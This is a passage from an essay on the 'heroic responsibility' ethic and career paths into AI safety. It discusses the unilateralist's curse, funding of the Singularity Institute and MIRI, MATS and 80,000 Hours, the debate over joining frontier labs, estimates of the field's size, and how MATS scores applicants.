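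Several readers took this as a reason to reject the ethic. They argued that a good hospital protects patients through habits and teams, so that nobody's life depends on whether one staff member feels heroic that day. If anyone could reopen any decision, work on the ward would stop. It would also be hard to hold people to account. If everybody is responsible for everything and Alice makes a mistake, Bob and Carol are just as guilty for failing to notice it. The nurse had predicted in her own post that average people who adopted the ethic under average conditions would get in one another's way, and her hunch was that 99% of them would quit within a year.

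Defenders replied that people could follow the rule without making a scene. A nurse who wants her patients to live, and who sees that the hospital mostly works, will follow its procedures and take care not to disrupt its work. If she could do more good by improving the procedures, she should do that.

This is a fair reply, but it makes the ethic much less distinctive. On a well-run ward, a heroically responsible nurse would behave just like an ordinary conscientious one unless the procedures failed. Heroics can also hide failures. If staff stay late every night to cover for a missing colleague, the ward looks fully staffed to the people who set its budget.

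The comparison between nursing and AI is also imperfect. Nurses repeat their work, and hospitals have learned their routines from many earlier cases. Somebody who hopes to make the first superhuman AI safe has no such routines to trust, and one participant in the discussion argued that heroism suits a task that only has to succeed once. But such a task also gives the hero no practice. Karnofsky had made much the same complaint about the Singularity Institute's plan two years earlier.

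The nurse decided not to teach the idea to her colleagues, whom she admired. She expected them either to think she looked down on them or to accept the idea and burn out. She had accepted it herself, and thought she would probably leave nursing.

### Trusting other people

Her fear of seeming to look down on people relates to another complaint, that the ethic assumes nobody else can be trusted to do their job. One critic said that in Harry's place he would have told Professor McGonagall about the bullies, watched what happened, and escalated if it didn't stop. Defenders answered that this was a good example of heroic responsibility, because someone taking ordinary responsibility would have stopped after telling McGonagall.

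On this reading, someone who follows the ethic has to judge how far to trust each person. A nurse has to eat to stay alive and help her patients, but she relies on a baker for bread rather than growing her own wheat. If somebody lets her down, she concludes that she trusted them too much and adjusts.

By then the two sides hardly disagreed about what Hermione should do, but they still disagreed about whether Harry's speech was good advice. The critic thought that people who are told everything is their fault will try to fix everything themselves, and that anxious people will just blame themselves. The defender thought that people think harder when they will be blamed for any failure than when they have only been given an instruction. Neither had much evidence, and the defender admitted that he might be generalizing from his own mind.

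The critic preferred subsidiarity, a principle best known from Catholic social teaching. Under this principle, everyone is responsible, but the people closest to a problem and best equipped for it should deal with it first. Others should support them, and take over only if they can't do it. This works for Hermione and the intern about as well as Harry's rule does, with the advantage that people can also use it to judge when to hold back.

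Another objection to "it's always your fault" is arithmetical. Suppose that any one of five pupils could have stopped the bullying and none did. If each accepts all the blame, together they have accepted 500% of it. Game theorists divide credit and blame using the Shapley value, which averages what each person would add over every order in which the group could have assembled. Here it gives each pupil a fifth. Harry's rule is therefore false as a belief about blame, but it might still be useful as a policy if each pupil acts as though nobody else will. If the action is telling a teacher, all five can do it without harm.

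Taken literally, the rule would make you responsible for every unsolved problem in the world, which is absurd. The usual answer is that you choose one problem and take responsibility for every part of it, including the parts that belong to other departments. On this view, you take on the responsibility because you care about the result, and nobody else can impose it on you. This is sensible, but it implicitly drops Harry's "whatever happens, no matter what".

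### Fanatics and fallible people

*Heroic responsibility is morally neutral* (2025) objects to the word "heroic" because people can take responsibility for bad goals as well as good ones. Martin Luther King could have remained a minister in one church, but he took responsibility for leading a national movement that nobody had assigned to him, as Osama bin Laden did for a global jihad. Some campaigners will do whatever it takes to get houses built, and some neighbours are just as determined to block them. The essay argues that readers should check whether a goal is right before they cheer on the person pursuing it.

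One reader replied that he still judges people's character by how hard they try to do what is right, and thinks less of somebody who holds a belief and ignores what follows from it. But he also blames people who don't take care to check that they are right, so his view seems close to the essay's.

Other critics in the community think that spreading the ethic could do harm. Destroying things is easier than building them, so if everybody acts boldly on their own values, a few people with terrible values could outweigh the rest. Boards, courts and the separation of powers exist partly to contain such people, and somebody who thinks that following rules doesn't excuse failure has less reason to respect those checks. These critics suspect that the ethic helped produce the race between AI companies, each of which can say it is trying to save the world. Defenders doubt that the companies' leaders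 are motivated by anything like Yudkowsky's idea, and point out that he has written at length about keeping ethical rules when the stakes are high. They also note that bad people won't stop acting boldly because good people do.

A more practical objection is that well-meaning people make mistakes. An effective altruist who often takes on the heroic mindset himself has argued against encouraging it in others. If 100 people each solve 1% of a problem, they solve it, but if each tries to solve all of it and manages 0.01%, 99% of it remains unsolved. He also thought the mindset leads people to cut corners that matter, undervalue management and maintenance, and talk themselves into long shots, deciding that a plan is worth trying if it has even a 1% chance of working when the real chance is more like one in a million. Someone with perfect judgment would avoid these mistakes, but he thought most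 people would do better to lean towards the normal way of doing things.

The reply was that people do far more harm by taking too little responsibility than by taking too much. We notice when a reckless project collapses, but not when a billionaire never thinks about poverty. The critic largely accepted this about people in general, but his advice was for effective altruists, who already take on a lot of responsibility. The two positions are compatible, since the same advice can be good for a complacent person and bad for a driven one. Unfortunately, an essay about heroic responsibility will mostly attract driven readers.

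### The unilateralist's curse

Acting alone is dangerous even with good intentions. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when each of several people could do something that affects everybody, and each has to judge whether it would do good. If any one of them may go ahead, the most optimistic person decides for everyone, and that person is often the one who has made a mistake. The winner of an auction tends to overpay for the same reason.

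Suppose five people could each publish a dangerous discovery. Publishing would do harm, but each of them independently has a 10% chance of misjudging it as good. If any one of them may publish alone, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Under majority rule, at least three of the five would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is about 0.9%.

The formula from the seizure experiment also applies here. The more people who are able to act, the more likely it is that somebody will, which helps a man having a seizure but is a problem when the act is harmful. With ten people, the harmful publication happens 65% of the time, and with twenty, 88% of the time, even though no individual has become more careless.

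Requiring everyone's agreement can block good acts. Suppose five people must all agree to an act that is good, and each independently has a 90% chance of recognizing that it is. A single mistaken objection is enough to stop the act, so the group blocks it 41% of the time.

| Rule for five people | A harmful act goes ahead | A good act gets blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 41% | 0.001% |
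| A majority must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

Majority rule looks best here only because the table doesn't account for how bad each mistake is. If good and harmful proposals are equally common, letting anyone act beats majority rule only when the good act does about 47 times as much good as the harmful one does harm. By symmetry, requiring unanimity beats majority rule only when the harm is about 47 times as large as the benefit. The figures also don't include the time a vote takes.

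The figures also depend on people making mistakes independently. If all five got their opinion from the same trusted friend, they would be right or wrong together, and a harmful act would go ahead 10% of the time under any of the three rules. Voting therefore adds very little protection when people defer to one another.

### When to act alone

Somebody who has spotted a neglected problem has to work out why nobody else has acted. The bystander experiments suggest that the others are waiting, while the unilateralist's curse raises the possibility that they may have considered the same idea and decided against it. These explanations call for opposite responses. In the example of the five people, suppose you judge the act to be good, and good and harmful were equally likely beforehand. Based on your judgment alone, there is a 90% chance that it is good. If you then learn that the other four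 each considered it and judged it harmful, the odds become 729 to 1 that it is harmful. If they never thought about it, their inaction is almost no evidence either way. Asking them usually takes little effort and would settle which situation you are in.

Letting any one person act makes sense when a mistake would do little harm and a delay would do a lot. This is true of reporting the smoke, where a false alarm causes some embarrassment, and of the intern going to see the department heads. It would not be true if she spent the company's money on a recall, because a mistake would be expensive and the owner might have reasons she doesn't know about for not ordering a recall.

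When several people could each take an action that might do great and irreversible harm, there is a strong case for requiring wide agreement first, even though this will block some good actions. Taking responsibility may then mean refusing to act. By the usual account, three officers on a Soviet submarine had to agree before it could fire a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis, and only Vasily Arkhipov refused. When there is time to talk and the possible gains and losses are of similar size, a majority vote among people who have formed their views independently will usually do better than either requiring wide agreement or letting one person decide.

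The early Singularity Institute asked its supporters to work on a problem that almost everyone ignored, and also to help build a superhuman AI and switch it on. A volunteer who spent her evenings on the problem risked little besides her time and didn't need anyone's permission. But in building the AI and switching it on, a handful of people who had selected one another for their commitment to the plan would have been deciding for everyone alive.

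## How the career path was built

The Singularity Institute never built that AI, but its search for people to help produced an early version of the route that newcomers follow today. In December 2009, Anna Salamon, a researcher at the institute, invited LessWrong readers to apply for its Visiting Fellows programme. The institute covered fellows' room, board and airfare but paid no other stipend. Applicants sent an email saying why they were interested and what they could do, and Salamon and her colleagues decided whether to ask for more. She had already done the first screening for the institute's earlier call for volunteers and interns, so for a while many people trying to enter the field went through her.

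Her appeal still drew on the heroic ethic. In *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, she wrote that capable people had failed to get in touch because they weren't sure they were good enough, and that this kind of timidity "destroys the world, by failing to save it". Her less heroic remedy was that they should send an email and let the institute be the one to say no. An admissions process, rather than the applicants themselves, could then judge whether they were fit to help save the world.

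In the comments, an 18-year-old who had recently dropped out of high school asked which skills would make them useful in a few years. Salamon suggested practising how to weigh evidence, learning mathematics, physics or programming, getting better with people, and exercising regularly. She told the teenager not to rely on this general advice and to email her about their own strengths, because people seemed to choose much better when they talked it over with others. Meanwhile, a donor was offering job coaching to people who planned to earn money and give some of it to reducing existential risk. A software developer from Sweden who had spent five weeks of holiday with the fellows came back to the Bay Area to look for a job, partly to earn money to donate to that cause.

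The institute relied on a few rich supporters to pay for all this. According to *SIAI* (2011), a LessWrong reader's study of the institute's tax filings, three donors gave a total of $323,000 in 2007, and the largest gift was $125,000 from Peter Thiel.

### Retreats, camps and courses

After the institute became MIRI, it offered newcomers something more structured than an open-ended visit. In August 2019, MIRI held its fifth annual summer programme with the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that Salamon had helped to found. Over 16 days, mathematicians, computer scientists and programmers took lessons in rationality, learned how MIRI saw the alignment problem, and worked on open research questions alongside its staff. This let them try the research, and presumably let the staff see them work before offering anyone a job. The organisers wrote their announcement of the programme in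 advance to attract applicants, so it is good evidence that they meant to "boost participants, as far as possible", but not that anybody improved.

By then, the field had a large professional funder. Karnofsky, who had declined to recommend the Singularity Institute in 2012, was running Open Philanthropy, which was funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. (It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025.) According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), it had given MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about MIRI's research agenda. It wasn't convinced that MIRI's approach was better than the alternatives, and it found the work's technical quality hard to judge. A year later it gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years.

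MIRI also had private supporters. Its *Transparency and Financials* page lists 4,488 donors since 2000, ten of whom have given at least $500,000 each. Several of these large donors made their money in cryptocurrency. So although MIRI paid its researchers regular salaries, its own income still depended on a few people continuing to believe in it.

Open Philanthropy also began funding doctoral students in 2018. They stayed in ordinary university departments with their own supervisors, so people could enter the field without moving to Berkeley. That year, volunteers started AI Safety Camp, where small teams worked on a research question for a few months, mostly online. Newcomers could find out whether they liked the work without committing to a doctorate.

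People with no contacts could start with a course. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit in London, grew out of a reading course on AI safety that began in Cambridge around 2021. Participants followed a set syllabus and met online each week in small groups with a facilitator. These courses made the main arguments much easier to learn, but left some people stuck after the introduction. These people had assumed that another course would lead to research, then found that the next step was a fellowship that rejected most applicants.

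MATS, which also began in 2021, took people who already had some ability and gave them a mentor, an income and a project. AI companies followed with programmes of their own. In December 2023, OpenAI offered graduate students a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Five months later, OpenAI dissolved the team that had announced the fellowship. Anthropic launched its own fellows programme at the end of 2024, paying outsiders to do safety research for several months with guidance from its staff. By then the British government had set up its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), so people could also do this work as civil servants.

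People who would once have emailed Salamon could now approach many separate gatekeepers. Someone MIRI found unpromising might still impress a professor, a grantmaker, a MATS mentor or a government recruiter. However, many of the organisations involved had the same funders and hired one another's alumni, so they didn't judge candidates entirely independently.

### Where do I add most?

80,000 Hours made career advice, which Salamon had given by email, its main activity. MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded it in Oxford in 2011 and named it after the number of hours in a working life (40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years). Donors fund it, so its guides, job board and one-to-one advice are free. Since 2025, it has focused on helping people work on the risks of advanced AI.

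Its method compares problems before it compares jobs. An adviser asks how much good it would do to solve a problem, how much progress extra effort would bring, and how few people are working on it. These fit together as a product:

Good done per extra person = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more effort) × (% more effort per extra person)

If n people already work on the problem, one more adds 100/n percent to the effort. Somebody who joins ten people therefore does a hundred times as much good as somebody who joins a thousand, if the other two factors are equal. The formula can be used to quantify the difference between the volunteer of 2005 and the fellow of 2026.

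Personal fit comes next, meaning how good someone would be at a particular job compared with the people who usually do it. A mediocre mathematician who is very good at running an office may do more for AI safety by running one, even if she finds the mathematics more heroic. Then she has to consider what is usually called replaceability, meaning what would happen if she turned the job down and somebody else took it.

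Suppose you could either take a research job, where your work would be worth 100 points a year, or help run a fellowship, where it would be worth 40. If you decline the research job, the organisation will hire the runner-up, whose work there would be worth 85. If you take it, she will do her next-best option, which is worth, say, 50. The fellowship looks better only if you ignore that 50 and compare the fellowship's 40 points with the 15 you would add by taking the research job.

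| Who gets the research job | Your work | The runner-up's work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| You | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| The runner-up | 40 | 85 | 125 |

Taking the job now adds 25 points. If there is a 30% chance that the organisation would rather leave the job empty than hire the other applicant, it adds 35.5. But if she would give up on the field after being rejected, her 50 becomes 0, and it would be better to let her have the job. The answer depends on facts about a stranger that applicants almost never know. In 2015, 80,000 Hours told readers that it had overemphasised replaceability.

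Even with invented numbers, thinking about replaceability changes what a person feels responsible for. Under Harry's rule, you are responsible for whether the problem gets solved, but under replaceability you are responsible only for the difference between you doing the job and a competent stranger doing it. This can be a relief. It also allows you to decline work that somebody else would do nearly as well, which is dangerous if everybody reasons this way about a job that nobody has taken. Each bystander in the seizure experiment could have given the same excuse.

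### From a course to a job

The fellow imagined earlier began with a BlueDot course, which took some of his evenings for a few weeks. He then applied by 18 January 2026 to MATS, a 12-week programme that ran from June to August. He could do it in Berkeley, in London or at home, depending on his mentor's preference. The programme gave him $15,000 to live on and $12,000 for the computing power his experiments needed. It also covered housing, meals and travel, and assigned him a research manager. Mentors came from frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, from nonprofits, and from the British government's institute.

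About three-quarters of MATS fellows continue into a funded extension of six to twelve months. If he is one of them, he'll need a job sometime between the end of February and the end of August 2027, more than a year after he applied. He can do useful research in the meantime, but that is a long time to be a trainee if he thinks the decisive years for AI have already begun.

The announcement he read was also an advertisement. In it, Marius Hobbhahn, the head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that Apollo almost certainly wouldn't have happened without MATS. Hobbhahn is well placed to know, but he is also a former fellow and a MATS mentor, and MATS had no reason to quote fellows who found the programme unhelpful.

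Hiring can take as long as the training. One experienced professional who wanted to move into AI safety went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews and a trial period. Employers have some reason to be careful, since one organisation found that candidates with impressive careers did surprisingly badly in trials, while a less obvious candidate did very well. But a long process also favours applicants who can afford to wait, and this one left the team without a manager for eight months.

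### Pay then and now

Yudkowsky's first income from the field was a research fellowship that came with rent-free housing from the Atkinses. In November 2002, he was looking for a new funder. He wrote in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship* that $24,000 a year without the housing would be enough to survive on but probably not to attend conferences, and that $32,000 would more realistically replace what he had lost. If nobody came forward, he would work full-time on the singularity until his savings ran dangerously low.

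The institute paid Yudkowsky through grants until 2005 and by salary from 2006. Its tax filing for 2009 lists his pay as $95,550. In the discussion under *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), an early draft of the same reader's study, he said his salary was about $84,000 and that the payroll company had mistakenly counted January 2010 as part of 2009. Removing one of the thirteen months leaves about $88,000, which roughly fits his explanation. According to the finished study, *SIAI*, the institute's total officer pay had fallen steadily since a jump in 2006, even as donations grew.

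| Year | Position | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Until 2002 | Yudkowsky's research fellowship | $24,000 a year and free housing |
| 2009 | Yudkowsky's salary | About $84,000 a year, by his account |
| 2009 | SIAI visiting fellow | Room, board and airfare if needed |
| Summer 2026 | MATS fellow | $15,000 for 12 weeks, with housing, meals and travel |
| Autumn 2026 | MATS fellow | $5,000 a month for 10 weeks, with housing, meals and travel |

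At the summer rate, a year at MATS would pay $65,000. Yudkowsky's $24,000 was worth roughly $44,000 in 2026 prices, so a trainee now earns about 50% more than the founder of the field's first institute did, with free housing in both cases. In autumn 2026, MATS lowered the weekly stipend slightly and raised the compute budget to $8,000 a month, which is more than the stipend. MATS also pays for housing, meals and travel.

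Permanent jobs pay much more than a MATS stipend. In 2025, Anthropic advertised jobs for alignment researchers at over $300,000 a year, more than four times the stipend's annual rate. MIRI had also become a substantial employer. Its tax filing for 2023, published by ProPublica, shows that it spent about $4.1 million on pay. It took in only $1.9 million that year and covered the gap from reserves, which it didn't have in 2002.

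Even Yudkowsky's comparatively modest salary caused an argument. A commenter on the tax filings thought that someone who asked for donations because any extra dollar might save the world should take a smaller salary and live somewhere cheaper. Others replied that leaving Silicon Valley would cut the institute off from donors and recruits. When a small donor asked how he spent his salary, Yudkowsky answered, "My salary is my own, to do with as I wish." Most employees would agree with him, but his answer is hard to reconcile with the principle he had set out in 2001, using an example in which Carol accepted Bob's money only to have more time for writing AIs.

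### Should he work at a frontier lab?

If the fellow gets an offer from a frontier lab, his advisers may disagree about whether he should accept it. In early 2024, 80,000 Hours thought some of its readers should join labs, and that even a job outside safety could be the best next step for some. According to its guide, a leading but careful AI project could do enormous good, and staff at a fast-growing lab learn a great deal and gain valuable connections. 80,000 Hours also told readers to take "an enormous amount of care" before joining an organisation that might be a huge force for harm, and said that whether to join depended on the person and the role.

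Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of AI Safety Camp, argued in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024) that even safety researchers did more harm than good at these companies. In his view, methods for inspecting and aligning a model also help a company turn it into a product, and research on dangerous abilities can inspire other people to build them. He doubted that general safety methods could catch up while other engineers kept making the systems more complex and more connected. Managers can also reassign researchers who joined to work on safety, and fire them if they refuse. He added that employing safety researchers makes a company look serious about safety, which helps it recruit idealists, lobby politicians and attract customers.

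80,000 Hours replied in the comments that it disagreed, and that it listed only jobs consistent with its guide. It had already removed one job that Ellen had complained about, a software engineering position that seemed to have more to do with making AI more capable than the original advertisement had suggested. (This exchange took place before OpenAI dissolved its long-term safety team in May 2024, so it isn't a guide to what 80,000 Hours recommends today.)

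Ellen also pointed out that people could go straight from the job board to an application without reading the guide. He suggested putting a link to its advice on avoiding harm just above the button that opens each lab's job advertisement. This seems right whoever is correct about the labs, because applicants who skip the guide could otherwise miss that advice.

One commenter defended working at labs by appealing to replaceability. If a safety-minded person declines a job, the lab will hire someone less skilled and less worried about safety, and will still advertise its concern for safety, only a little less convincingly. The commenter added that an organisation's beliefs depend on the people in it. This might even be a reason to take jobs in capabilities (making AI more powerful), because managers can easily dismiss warnings from a safety department but may listen to an ordinary engineer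 who is worried.

However, if the lab can easily find somebody nearly as good, the newcomer's research doesn't add much either. The case for joining must then rest mostly on his influence over colleagues, and they may influence him more than he influences them.

Ellen answered that the decision is also collective. One person's refusal hardly affects a lab, but if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending these jobs, a whole community might conclude that the labs had broken their side of the bargain. The labs would then have to recruit without that community's support, and he preferred to see them staffed by less talented people. This is a good objection to using replaceability to write advice for thousands of readers, since an adviser can change who applies, but it doesn't show that the result would be safer. The labs might slow down for lack of good staff, or they might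 carry on with fewer staff who worry about where the labs are going. The two sides disagreed mainly about which of these would happen, and neither had tested it.

### Founders, managers and policy staff

Most of the path described so far leads to research. Chris Clay found this path narrow. After finishing a selective fellowship for people not yet at university, he spent six months applying to other programmes without success. In *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers*, Clay (2025) argued that leaders in the field broadly agree that research isn't its most neglected career, yet nearly all the entry programmes are for researchers. He cited a survey in which 25 leaders of effective altruism identified leadership, policy expertise and media work as more neglected.

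In his view, the imbalance reinforces itself. Programmes pick people for their research ability, and the programmes' alumni can then more easily show employers that they share the field's values. This gives them an advantage even for jobs in management or advocacy, where their research ability may be of little use. Young people notice who gets hired and aim for research as well.

Experienced professionals have met the same problem as applicants. Some who applied for operations jobs were interviewed by people who had never done operations work, or found that one advertisement combined several different jobs. Several people told a public health worker with more than twenty years' experience, mostly in government, that former officials were too rigid for AI safety. Another applicant, who had managed products for a decade, was advised to show initiative by building something, but nobody could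 say what. Yudkowsky's scare page for programmers had a similar flaw, because people self-directed enough to build the right thing without being told may not be looking for a job.

Ryan Kidd made the case for founders in *AI safety undervalues founders*, published in November 2025. Kidd is a physicist who became co-executive director of MATS, according to BlueDot Stories' *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*. He acknowledged his obvious stake in the matter and described his post as mostly "hot takes" with less evidence than he would have liked.

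Kidd argued that a good founder creates jobs and training for many people, while a researcher mostly adds their own work. Yet AI safety researchers have higher status, better pay and easier access to useful offices and advisers than founders do. He also thought the people most worried about catastrophe tend to be cautious, sceptical and fond of theory, which doesn't help them start companies or persuade investors. Some grantmakers had deliberately slowed the growth of young organisations, partly because they feared rapid expansion would lower the field's quality. He wanted podcasts to interview more founders, career guides to treat founding as a serious option, and funders to ask for specific new organisations.

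One commenter replied that the most obvious founders in AI safety were the people who started OpenAI, Anthropic and arguably DeepMind, and that their example was a poor argument for founding organisations. The commenter wanted more people to start organisations, but only those who had worked out their own view of the problem, usually by writing about it in public. A founder's judgment matters more in a charity than in a business, because a charity that does nothing useful can keep going for years if its funders like it, while a business that makes something useless eventually runs out of customers. The commenter expected young founders without such judgment to end up selling labs the simulated tasks on which they train their models.

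Kidd answered that he knew of only two start-ups from the AI safety community that did this, compared with about 150 organisations that promoted safety. The commenter expected many more, because the business had only recently become profitable. Another critic questioned how much people multiply their impact by working through others, arguing that somebody who recruits ten researchers has achieved little if all ten drift towards problems that are easy to work on but don't matter.

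For autumn 2026, MATS added a track for founders and field-builders and another on biosecurity, and moved to three fellowships a year. It also encouraged applications from policy professionals who write well and know how government works, including people with backgrounds in national security or US–China relations. The first fellows on the founders' track started on 28 September 2026 and will finish on 4 December. MATS says the form they used to apply takes one to two hours to complete.

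## Numbers on growth, admission and later employment

Nobody keeps a register of the people who have entered AI safety by these routes, so their number has to be estimated. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese (2025) estimated the workforce at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, which count two half-time workers as one. About 600 did technical work, such as testing models or studying what goes on inside them, and about 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. His estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100, so by his figures the technical side doubled in three years and the rest grew fivefold.

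The fivefold growth figure is probably too high. In his 2025 table, organisations that already existed in 2022 account for 294 of the non-technical FTEs. Some have surely grown since, but they are unlikely to have employed only 100 people between them in 2022, so the earlier count probably missed some. In the trend he fitted to the years 2010 to 2025, the non-technical side grows by about 30% a year, which would roughly double it in three years.

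### How good is the count?

McAleese listed every organisation he could find, with some help from Google's Gemini Deep Research tool. He then checked each one's team page, LinkedIn and publications, and made what he called "an intuitive guess" at its number of FTEs. An early version of the table accidentally included two estimates for the same organisation, Apart Research, one of 10 FTEs and the other of 40. After a reader noticed, he replaced them with a single estimate of 30.

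McAleese's figures for the early years are too high because he assumed that every organisation had always been its present size. Google DeepMind has 30 FTEs in the table and dates from 2010, so his model counts 30 safety researchers there in 2010 as well. This assumption largely explains his estimate of about 50 people in the whole technical field in 2015. A reader who had been around at the time guessed at most 30, and McAleese agreed that his own estimate was too high.

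McAleese probably undercounted the labs' current safety staff. He estimated that Anthropic had 40 full-time-equivalent technical staff working on safety, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, based partly on the research they had published. Those figures would make the British government's AI Security Institute, with 50, a bigger employer of technical safety researchers than any of the companies. One reader thought DeepMind's team had more than 40 people. McAleese accepted that he might have underestimated the labs, which had been growing quickly and also employ people who work on safety only some of the time.

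He also left out many academics. In the discussion under *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a university researcher pointed out that he had really counted the staff of AI safety organisations, while plenty of people do the same work without the label. The conference papers suggest that this matters a lot. In 2026 a group of researchers used a language model to sort the papers accepted at three big machine-learning conferences, and it classed 999 of that year's papers as AI safety, with one conference still to come. They could retrieve the full text of 954, and only 150 of those had a link to a safety organisation or funder on their list. (Papers aren't people, and the model sorted them by title and abstract alone.)

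Other errors inflate the count. McAleese counted 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but somebody who works there replied that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Still, most of the criticism points to an undercount. One reader noticed that McAleese had revised his figures for past years upwards, and estimated that he might be missing another 50 to 100%. That would bring the technical total to 900 to 1,200 people. McAleese replied that the rise came partly from listing more organisations and partly from his new way of modelling past years.

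Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. Applying his growth rates to his 2025 figures gives about 1,400, but his previous model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, and he later counted 604. In March, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. This rough estimate is based on how the AI companies staff themselves and can't replace a count of the field.

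Rough totals are enough for the career advisers' formula, in which one more person adds 100/n percent to the effort. If n is 1,100, a newcomer adds 0.09%. The Singularity Institute's 2004 bulletin named two developers and thanked nine volunteers, so a twelfth person would have added 9%. By this measure alone, a volunteer in 2005 had about a hundred times as much reason as a fellow in 2026 to think her own effort mattered. Doubling McAleese's estimate would double that ratio.

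The count doesn't show why people do the work. A researcher motivated by fear of human extinction and an official who transferred to the European AI Office for better hours each count as one FTE.

### Who got into MATS

Much more detailed figures on admission to MATS come from 31 short analyses, dated 10 May 2026, which are almost certainly the internal work of MATS (2026). The website they appear on isn't MATS's own and names no author, but whoever wrote them had the programme's application records and its mentors' ratings of fellows, and made recommendations for the next round. The analyses also mention that someone called Sanyu re-ran part of the scoring, and they cite a memo by Chris Ackerman. According to their MATS profiles, Sanyu Rajakumar runs the application process and Chris Ackerman is a research manager.

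An AI probably did some of that work. The technical notes to MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* mention CLAUDE.md, a file programmers use to give standing instructions to Anthropic's coding assistant. This may be why some of the written summaries don't match the tables above them. The tables are safer to rely on where they differ. According to the summary in MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, for example, the share of applicants with a bachelor's degree grew, but in the table it fell from 44% to 35%.

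Until 2026, mentors' research groups mostly sorted their own applicants. For the summer 2026 programme, MATS introduced a central review, in which a language model screened out people who clearly fell short and then graded the rest against a rubric. Those with good enough grades could apply to particular mentors, who ranked the ones they wanted. The numbers are from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*.

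| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Taken further by at least one mentor | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

MATS rounds this to 2,200 applicants, 600 in the last stage and 120 offers, or about 5.5%. The 600 seems to refer to the empirical track alone, where 638 people reached that stage. The other 63 people mentors ranked went on a waiting list.

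The biggest cut came before any mentor had read an application, when 1,187 people, more than half of all applicants, passed the first screen but went no further after a language model graded them. In 2009, Salamon had urged people to apply and leave any rejection to the institute. Most rejections now come from software, although the records also contain some "special advances", so the grades weren't always final.

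### Scoring an invented applicant

The empirical track is for people who run experiments on AI models. MATS combined their grades into a single score:

Score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Before doing this, it multiplied the research grade by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the mentors' work, 0.85 if it was adjacent, and 0.60 if it was distant.

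The real scores run from 0 to 4, but this example uses marks out of 10 because they are easier to follow. Suppose an applicant gets 8 for research, 6 for machine-learning engineering, 9 for software, 5 for mathematics and 7 for soft skills. Her technical execution mark is 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 5, or 6.7. Her overall score is 0.5 × 8 + 0.35 × 6.7 + 0.15 × 7, or about 7.4.

If she did equally good research in marine biology and the model classed it as distant, her research mark would fall from 8 to 4.8 and her overall score from 7.4 to 5.8. To get back to 7.4, she would need full marks in machine-learning engineering, software, mathematics and soft skills. If her research were classed as adjacent instead, she would score 6.8.

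This is hard on people who change careers, but it isn't arbitrary. A mentor who has a fellow for 12 weeks may not want to spend six of them on the basics. When MATS tried other multipliers, none predicted the mentors' choices noticeably better. Still, the field wants experienced outsiders, and its main entry route favours people who already do similar work.

MATS says it chose the weights "by judgment". In *Are the composite weights right?*, it calculated which weights would have best predicted whom the mentors ranked. In the result, research's weight rose to 57% of the total, mathematics rose from 7% to 23%, soft skills fell from 15% to 5%, and machine-learning engineering fell from 17.5% to zero.

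The choice of weights hardly matters, though that last result looks dramatic. Given one randomly chosen applicant whom a mentor ranked and one whom nobody ranked, MATS's formula scores the first higher about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Weighting all five grades equally also gets about 67%, and the fitted weights get 71%, a difference small enough to be chance in a sample with only 65 ranked applicants. The invented applicant scores 7.4 under the fitted weights too.

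### Does the selection find good researchers?

Fitting the formula to mentors' choices can only help MATS reproduce those choices. To find out whether the people it picks do well, MATS compared applications from three earlier rounds with the ratings mentors gave fellows during the programme. Its *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in those ratings. The summary gives the figure as under 25% in every round, another mismatch with the table. Each calculation used fewer than 70 fellows, and a model fitted to so few people tends to appear more accurate than it is.

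The ratings are also crude. Mentors were supposed to rate research, knowledge of the field and commitment to the mission separately, but fellows who did well on one usually did well on all three. MATS suspects a halo effect, in which a mentor who likes a fellow rates them higher on everything. The average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four rounds, so by this measure the fellows got neither better nor worse. But an average could easily miss a change in the spread of ability. One person who knew both an early round and a recent one thought that the early one had more impressive top fellows and also more very incompetent people.

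MATS's firmest conclusion is about CodeSignal, a commercial coding test. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* shows that in all three rounds, applicants with high scores were more likely to get in, but once in, they got no better ratings than fellows with low scores. MATS recommended giving the test less weight or dropping it.

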